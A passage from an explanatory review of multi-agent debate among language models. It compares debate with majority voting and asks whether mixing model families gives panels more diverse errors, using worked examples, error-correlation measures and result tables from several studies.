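where *S* is the total of the copy's tally before the round and *C* is all the support added during it. Suppose the tally starts at 5 and each round adds five units for the replies and one for the copy's own check. With δ at 0.2, the expected belief rises by 1.8 points in the first round, 1.2 in the second and 0.9 in the third. Meanwhile the copies' answers become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. On all the benchmarks except MATH500, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined, with or without debate training.

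Here, the model learns to tell a sound solution from a flawed one when given both. Its copies still supply the solutions, so if they all share a misconception about a problem, there is no sound solution to compare with the flawed ones.

### Facilitators and assigned sides

A facilitator can also help a panel choose among its answers. In a study of GPT-4 published in *PLOS Digital Health* in October 2025, five copies discussed 325 medical exam questions with a facilitator and did better than a majority vote. But when all five started with a wrong answer, the discussion never led them to the right one. This suggests that the discussion helped the panel choose right answers that at least one copy had already given.

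The facilitator reads every answer, so it also adds another attempt at the question. Having it choose among the five first answers, before any discussion, would separate its contribution from the discussion's. The exam questions may also have been in GPT-4's training data. That would raise the scores of both the vote and the discussion, but it could help the discussion more if a copy that didn't produce a memorised answer can still identify it when another copy does.

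Debate with assigned sides also helped people choose in a NeurIPS 2026 study, where two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but AI judges showed no general gain. The human result shows that two copies can produce arguments that are useful to someone else. The AI result matters more for a panel of copies, because models also read the arguments there.

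### Several voices in one model

A model may not need separate copies to argue with itself. Kim and colleagues (January 2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that reasoning models do better partly because their long chains of thought resemble a conversation, with questions, objections and changes of perspective. In a causal test, they strengthened an internal feature associated with conversational surprise, and the model solved more arithmetic puzzles.

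This supports the idea that raising and answering objections improves reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that the objections come from distinct perspectives. A language model labelled the voices in the text, and it may have counted a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" as a new speaker when it was only a check within the same line of reasoning. The causal test doesn't depend on those labels in the same way, but strengthening the feature could also have made the model being tested check its work more often, which would help with arithmetic puzzles regardless of the number of voices.

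## Whether mixing model families restores diversity

Copies of one model make many of the same mistakes because they share their training. Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect that giving the copies different prompts changes only the style of their answers, not the pattern of their errors, though they call this speculative. An alternative is a mixed panel, with agents from different model families, such as OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Developers use different data and training methods, so their models may fail on different questions.

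Several papers report that mixed panels do better. How much better depends on what they compare the panel with.

### Three baselines for a mixed panel

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 100 questions.

| Questions | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | right | right |
| 15 | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | right |
| 15 | wrong | wrong |

A scores 75 and B scores 70. Suppose a debate between them keeps the 60 right answers they share and never solves the 15 questions they both miss. Its score then depends on the 25 questions that only one of them gets right. If it solves half of these, as a coin toss between the two answers would on average, it scores 72.5, the average of A's and B's scores. To beat A, it has to solve more than 60 percent of them, because always siding with A would solve 15 of the 25. It can't score more than 85, the panel's oracle accuracy.

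A debate that scores 74 therefore does better than the average member and worse than the best one.

With three models, a plain vote can beat every member without any debate. Suppose a third model, C, also scores 70. It is right on 52 of the 60 questions that A and B both get right, on 11 of the 15 that only A gets right, and on 7 of the 10 that only B gets right. If two models that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer, a vote among the three gets 60 + 11 + 7 = 78 questions right. A debate among the three that scores 77 would then beat the best single model, A, by 2 questions but fall 1 short of the vote.

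| Baseline | Its score | The debate's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 71.7 | +5.3 |
| Best member | 75 | +2 |
| Vote of the same three models | 78 | −1 |

A panel that beats its average member is useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best. Someone who does know would use that model alone, so the panel has to beat it to be useful to them. Only comparing the debate with a vote among the same models shows whether they gained anything by reading one another's answers.

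### How far families share errors

Mixing can help only on questions where the models split, and models that make the same mistakes split less often. In the example, A and B both miss 15 of the 100 questions and split on 25. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 7.5 and split on 40. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.38, so under Kish's formula the two models count as about 1.45 independent voters.

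*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of overlap in more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If models picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would match 33 percent of the time.

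Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers and architectures. This weakens the case for mixed panels, because these are the models people would most want to combine.

Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, since two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that the models' accuracy alone would produce:

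$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but independent errors. Suppose A and B choose among four options and give the same wrong answer on 9 of the 15 questions they both miss. They then agree on 69 percent of all questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 52.5 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 2.5 percent, so the expected agreement is 55 percent, and κ is 0.14/0.45, or about 0.31. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracies predict, and 1 means their answers are identical. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to every option, not only their chosen answers.

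More capable models made more similar mistakes by this measure too. Neither study tested debates, and both used models from 2025 or earlier. But their results are a reason not to assume that models from three developers will give three independent opinions.

Family names can also be misleading. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on output from its own R1 model, so it has ties to two families.

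### A mixture of GPT-4o-mini and Llama

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for mixing models in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They found that existing debate methods didn't reliably beat a single model, so they proposed mixing models and tested the idea with a method called Heter-MAD.

Heter-MAD keeps a debate method's prompts and rules but picks a model at random each time an agent writes. The candidates were GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, both from July 2024, chosen with equal probability. An agent can therefore write its first answer with one model and revise it with the other. With three agents, a quarter of the debates begin among copies, because the same model writes all three first answers.

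The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks in general knowledge, maths and programming. The last two columns give the mixed debate's lead in percentage points over debates that used only one of the models.

| Debate method | GPT only | Llama only | Mixed | Lead over their average | Lead over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' procedure | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 | +4.6 | +2.4 |
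| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 | +5.7 | +2.3 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 | +2.9 | +0.3 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 |

Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 8.2 percent from mixing models. That top figure is for Exchange-of-Thought and is relative to the two models' average, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. Compared with the better model, Exchange-of-Thought gains 2.3 points, and AgentVerse's gain becomes a loss.

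The gains of more than two points over the better model are some evidence that mixing models helps. Each model was better at different benchmarks, so part of the gain, though not all of it, could come from having the right model available for each subject. With Du and colleagues' procedure, the mixed debate averaged 76.7, while choosing the better of the two models separately for each benchmark would have averaged 75.8. On AGIEval, a collection of questions from exams for people, the mixed debate scored 70.1 percent, compared with 64.3 for the GPT debate and 62.2 for the Llama debate.

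Zhang and colleagues also sorted the questions into the same four groups as in the example above, according to which single-model debates solved them. They found that the mixed debate's gain came mainly from questions that only one of the models had solved, and that it rarely solved questions both had missed. We would expect this if mixing makes more right answers available but doesn't help the panel find answers that neither model could find alone.

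However, all these baselines are debates, and debate wasn't the best way to use GPT-4o-mini. Reasoning step by step on its own, it averaged 77.0 over the nine benchmarks, slightly more than the best mixed debate. Averaging the two models' scores can also give a misleading baseline. On the maths benchmark MATH, the mixed debate scored 71.1 percent, which the paper reports as 29 percent better than the average of the two models reasoning step by step. That average was only 55.0 percent because Llama did so badly, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 72.9 percent.

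A vote among GPT-4o-mini's own samples averaged 80.4 on the seven benchmarks where voting is possible, slightly above the 80.0 of the best mixed debate.

These comparisons are a little unfair to the mixed debate, because its prompts didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that adding that request improved both ordinary and mixed debates, so a mixed debate with better prompts might have outperformed the single model. To show that debate itself helps, it would also need to beat a vote of the same two models, and the paper doesn't report one. The result is evidence that mixing models improves debate, but not that the models need to debate to benefit from mixing.

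### Two mixed agents against sixteen copies

Yang and colleagues claim that two diverse agents can match or exceed sixteen copies. They compared panels of copies of one model (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B) with panels that mixed the three models. In debates, sixteen copies averaged 65.5 percent over seven benchmarks, while two mixed agents averaged 67.9 percent.

The 65.5 is an average of three panels of copies, one for each model, not the score of the best panel. The two mixed agents also had different personas, which the sixteen copies did not. Without personas, it took four mixed agents to beat the sixteen copies, and they scored 66.3 percent, less than one point higher.

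A panel of two can also contain only two of the three models, and leaving out the weakest would raise its score without any benefit from diversity. The GSM8K results suggest that something like this happened. A single agent scored 50.8 percent, while two mixed agents without personas scored 86.5 percent in a plain vote. Counting two votes can't produce such a jump, because the agents either agree or the tie-break picks one of their answers. The two agents must have been much better than the average single agent, or the vote must have replaced many unreadable answers with readable ones.

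The paper plots the three models' votes separately for all seven benchmarks, but it lists exact scores for each model only on formal logic. The table uses those scores to compare plain votes from the mixture and from the best panel of copies. At each panel size, the copies' score comes from whichever of the three models scored highest, which slightly favours the copies.

| Agents | Best copies | Mixed | Best copies with personas | Mixed with personas |
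|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 48.4 |
| 4 | 42.9 | 47.6 | 54.0 | 52.4 |
| 8 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 55.6 |
| 12 | 44.4 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 57.9 |
| 16 | 44.4 | 50.0 | 54.8 | 54.0 |

Without personas, mixed panels of four or more agents beat the best panels of copies by four to six points. With personas, mixed panels win at three sizes and lose at two, and their average lead is under two points. The test appears to have 126 questions, so even the largest lead is only seven questions. Still, the lead without personas holds at every size above two agents, and many papers on mixed panels leave out this comparison with the best copies.

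Yang and colleagues also compare mixed debates with debates among copies of the best single model. The mixture's lead is largest with eight agents, where it scored 53.2 percent and copies of Mistral scored 38.9. But this compares only debates, and Qwen and Llama did much better when they voted instead of debating. Eight copies of Llama with personas scored 52.4 percent in a plain vote, one fewer correct answer than the mixed debate.

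The mixed panels were also better at voting than at debating. These are their averages over the seven benchmarks, without personas.

| Agents | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| 4 | 69.9 | 66.3 |
| 8 | 72.6 | 71.3 |
| 12 | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| 16 | 73.6 | 70.8 |

The debates lasted four rounds, so they used at least four times as many model calls as the votes, but they scored lower at every size. Some of the paper's other vote averages differ between tables, but recalculating them from the individual benchmarks also puts the vote ahead when personas are used.

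### Between the worst and the best member

*M3MAD-Bench* compared mixed panels with the best and worst panels of copies. Each mixed panel had three agents from a pool of models with 7–8 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. The researchers used three debate methods: Du and colleagues' standard method, Liang and colleagues' method with an affirmative and a negative side, and Liu and colleagues' method, which gives each agent a different way of reasoning. The table shows averages over three text benchmarks and three benchmarks that include images.

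| Debate method | Worst copies | Mixed | Best copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Opposing sides, text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Different ways of reasoning, text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Standard, images | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Opposing sides, images | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| Different ways of reasoning, images | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

Only one of the six mixed panels beat the best copies, and its lead is doubtful. In the paper's main results, copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 49.5 percent with the same method on the same three image benchmarks, almost the same as the mixed panel's 49.6 percent.

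Much of the apparent contradiction between this result and Heter-MAD comes from the baseline. In the main results for the standard method on text, the three models' copies averaged 63.9, 69.6 and 72.2 percent, for an overall average of 68.6. The mixed panel scored 72.9, more than four points higher, which is a gain of about 6 percent. That gain would count as a success for mixing if it were reported the way Heter-MAD's results were.

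On the image benchmarks, the mixed panel scored close to its best member even though another member was very weak. With the standard method, copies of LLaVA-Next-7B averaged 30 percent, copies of the other two models averaged 58 and 62 percent, and the mixed panel reached 61.9 percent. Two competent agents can outvote a weak one whenever they agree, so the panel can score far above its members' average without any special knowledge from the weak member.

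*M3MAD-Bench* concludes that differences between models don't necessarily lead to distinct lines of reasoning. That may be right, but the experiment measured only final accuracy. A weak model could also contribute original ideas but make too many errors for the panel to use them.

Whether a mixed panel beats its best member also depends on the method used for that member. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's GSM-Hard test, Ministral's copies scored more than twice as high revising alone as debating. A mixed panel that included Ministral could therefore double the score of Ministral's debating copies and still do worse than its copies revising alone.

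### When weaker models mislead stronger ones

A model added for diversity is often weaker than the ones already in the debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna cite *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), in which Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found that debate can lower accuracy over time even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. The agents often changed right answers to wrong ones after reading their peers' reasoning.

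A plain vote would protect the panel in that situation, because two strong models that agree would outvote the weak one. In a debate, the weak model's argument can change a strong model's answer before the vote.

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate in such panels with a vote among samples from the same models in the same proportions. They formed 15 pairs of models and gave each panel two agents from the stronger model and one from the weaker. Three rounds of debate scored 83.0 percent on average, and a vote among nine samples scored 85.7 percent. When the weaker model had two of the three places, debate scored 79.8 percent and the vote 81.4 percent, but that gap could be due to chance.

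The exchange therefore clearly harmed the panels where the stronger model already had a majority. This fits the explanation that strong agents gave up right answers, although we can't tell from the scores alone which agent persuaded which. An exchange doesn't automatically move a panel towards its stronger agents' answers in the tally model either.

### Debate or vote in eighty mixed panels

The fairest test of whether different models benefit from an exchange also comes from Ferreira and colleagues, in September 2026. They built 80 panels of three models from a pool of 19 open models with up to 109 billion parameters. No panel contained two models of the same generation from the same developer. The researchers ranked the models as strong, middling or weak by how well they did alone, then made eight panels for each of the ten possible combinations of ranks. Each model appeared about equally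 often.

Each panel of three models debated every question for three rounds, which took nine model calls per question. As a control, the same three models each answered every question three times without seeing one another's answers, and the final answer was chosen by a vote among the nine. Both methods used the same hundred questions from each of four tasks: arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

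The debates averaged 88.4 percent and the votes 89.4. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 0.5 to 1.6 points, and a repeat with different questions gave a difference of 0.9 points. Debate scored higher in 83 of the 320 combinations of panel and task.

The paper also lists scores for panels of copies of each model, so mixed and unmixed panels can be compared. The first row of the table averages the unmixed panels' scores over the same 19 models.

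| Panel | Vote of nine | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, average of 19 models | 83.1 | 82.7 |
| Mixed, average of 80 panels | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Copies of Qwen3.5-27B | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Mixed, three strong models | 93.2 | 93.7 |

Mixing model families raised the vote's score by more than six points over the average panel of copies, and debate's score by almost as much. These are large gains, and the vote's gain required no discussion.

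Part of this gain comes from outvoting models that were very bad at one task. In debates among copies of the same model, Mistral-7B got 9 percent of the arithmetic problems right and Llama-3.2-3B got 37 percent, while most of the other models scored close to 100. A panel with one of these weak models and two that can do arithmetic will usually be right. Mixing is useful here because it protects against picking the wrong model, but that is different from combining two incomplete views of a problem.

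In the bottom half of the table, copies of Qwen3.5-27B did as well as the average panel of three different strong models, so a user who knew in advance that it was the best model would have had little reason to mix models. But some of the strong panels didn't include Qwen3.5-27B, so this doesn't show that adding other strong models to it wouldn't have helped.

Mixing helped some weaker models much more. In 19 combinations of panel and knowledge task, a debating panel of middling and weak models beat its best member's single answer by at least 10 points. Voting did better in those cases, with an average gain of 16.4 points, compared with 13.5 for debate. But a single answer is an easy baseline to beat for some of these models. Llama-3.2-3B got 17 percent right on MMLU with one answer and 45 percent with a vote of nine, so its own copies could produce a large gain without mixing.

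### When the exchange came closest to helping

Results for different kinds of panel suggest that stronger models make somewhat better use of debate. The table compares debate with the matching vote for some of the combinations Ferreira and colleagues tested.

| Members | Debate | Vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7 | 93.2 | +0.4 |
| Two strong, one weak | 91.7 | 92.2 | −0.6 |
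| Three middling | 87.0 | 88.2 | −1.2 |
| Two middling, one weak | 84.9 | 87.1 | −2.2 |
| One middling, two weak | 80.8 | 83.7 | −2.9 |
| Three weak | 75.6 | 76.7 | −1.1 |

Three strong models gained 0.4 points from debating. The gain is statistically significant but amounts to fewer than one question in two hundred. The clearest losses were in panels of middling and weak models. These models may be worse at judging arguments, and debate gives them more wrong arguments to judge.

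Debate also scored closer to the vote in five-agent panels made up of four different models, with one used twice. When the duplicated model was the weakest, debate averaged 90.5 percent and the vote 90.0, a difference within the margin of error. Debate led by 2.8 points on MMLU, the only task where a debate of this kind clearly won. With so many combinations tested, some apparent wins are likely due to chance.

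The first exchange corrected mistakes. In a test with ten panels, a vote on the three initial answers scored 84.6 percent. One round of revision raised the score to 87.2 percent, and further rounds barely changed it. The three weak-model agents gained most, going from 61.5 to 74.2 percent. These gains are consistent with the debate's loss to the vote of nine, because six more independent samples would also have raised the score.

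When a panel's first answers had a wrong majority, mixed panels also overturned it more often than panels of copies did, 63.7 percent of the time compared with 42.9 percent. Access to a different model's reasoning may explain the difference. But the two groups of panels didn't necessarily start with equally difficult mistakes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

A mixed vote can also use each model's accuracy on the task, which the debate does not. When Ferreira and colleagues weighted each vote by that accuracy, the vote's lead over debate grew from 1.0 to about 1.4 points. They set the weights using the same questions the models voted on, which could have inflated the lead, but the same weights gave the same lead on new questions. Setting the weights requires some questions with known answers. After that, a weighted vote takes no more compute than a plain vote.

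### When mixing should help

The example with A and B gives a simple condition for beating the best member. Let *a* be the number of questions that only the better model gets right, *b* the number that only the other model gets right, and *f* the share of these split questions that the panel solves. If the panel keeps the right answers they share, its lead over the better model is

$$f(a+b)-a$$

The lead is positive only if *f* is greater than $a/(a+b)$. In these examples, the lead changes with the models and with the panel's ability to pick the right answer.

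| Only the better model right | Only the other model right | Lead if the panel solves 60% | Lead if it solves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 15 | 10 | 0 | +5 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | +2.5 | +7.5 |
| 5 | 5 | +1 | +3 |

The first three rows have the same number of split questions, and the panel does better as the models get closer in skill. The models in the last row are equally good but make nearly the same mistakes, so even a panel that is good at choosing between answers gains little. Mixing therefore works best with models of similar skill that fail on different questions.

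The share of split questions that the panel solves is the hardest part to improve. When three or more models vote, agreement between two of them is some evidence that their answer is right, but it misleads when they share a misconception. In a debate, the agents have to judge the reasoning. *M3MAD-Bench* classified 100 failed debates by hand, in a sample not limited to mixed panels. In 17, a right answer appeared but the final selection missed it. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, which a better selection rule alone wouldn't have fixed.

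An outside check, such as running code, can improve answers in ways that agreement and argument can't. In the programming tests by Zhang and colleagues, AgentVerse let its agents run their programs and see the results. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it scored 85 percent when all its agents used GPT-4o-mini, while a single GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step scored 78 percent. Mixing in Llama lowered AgentVerse's score to 78.5, probably because Llama scored only 60 on its own. But on MBPP, another set of programming tasks, AgentVerse with GPT-4o-mini scored below the single model, even though its agents could run code.

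Before building a panel, anyone with a few hundred questions with known answers can count the four groups in the A and B example. The counts show which model is better, how many right answers the other would add, and how often the panel would have to choose correctly for adding it to be worthwhile. A plain vote on the same questions then gives the accuracy a debate has to beat.
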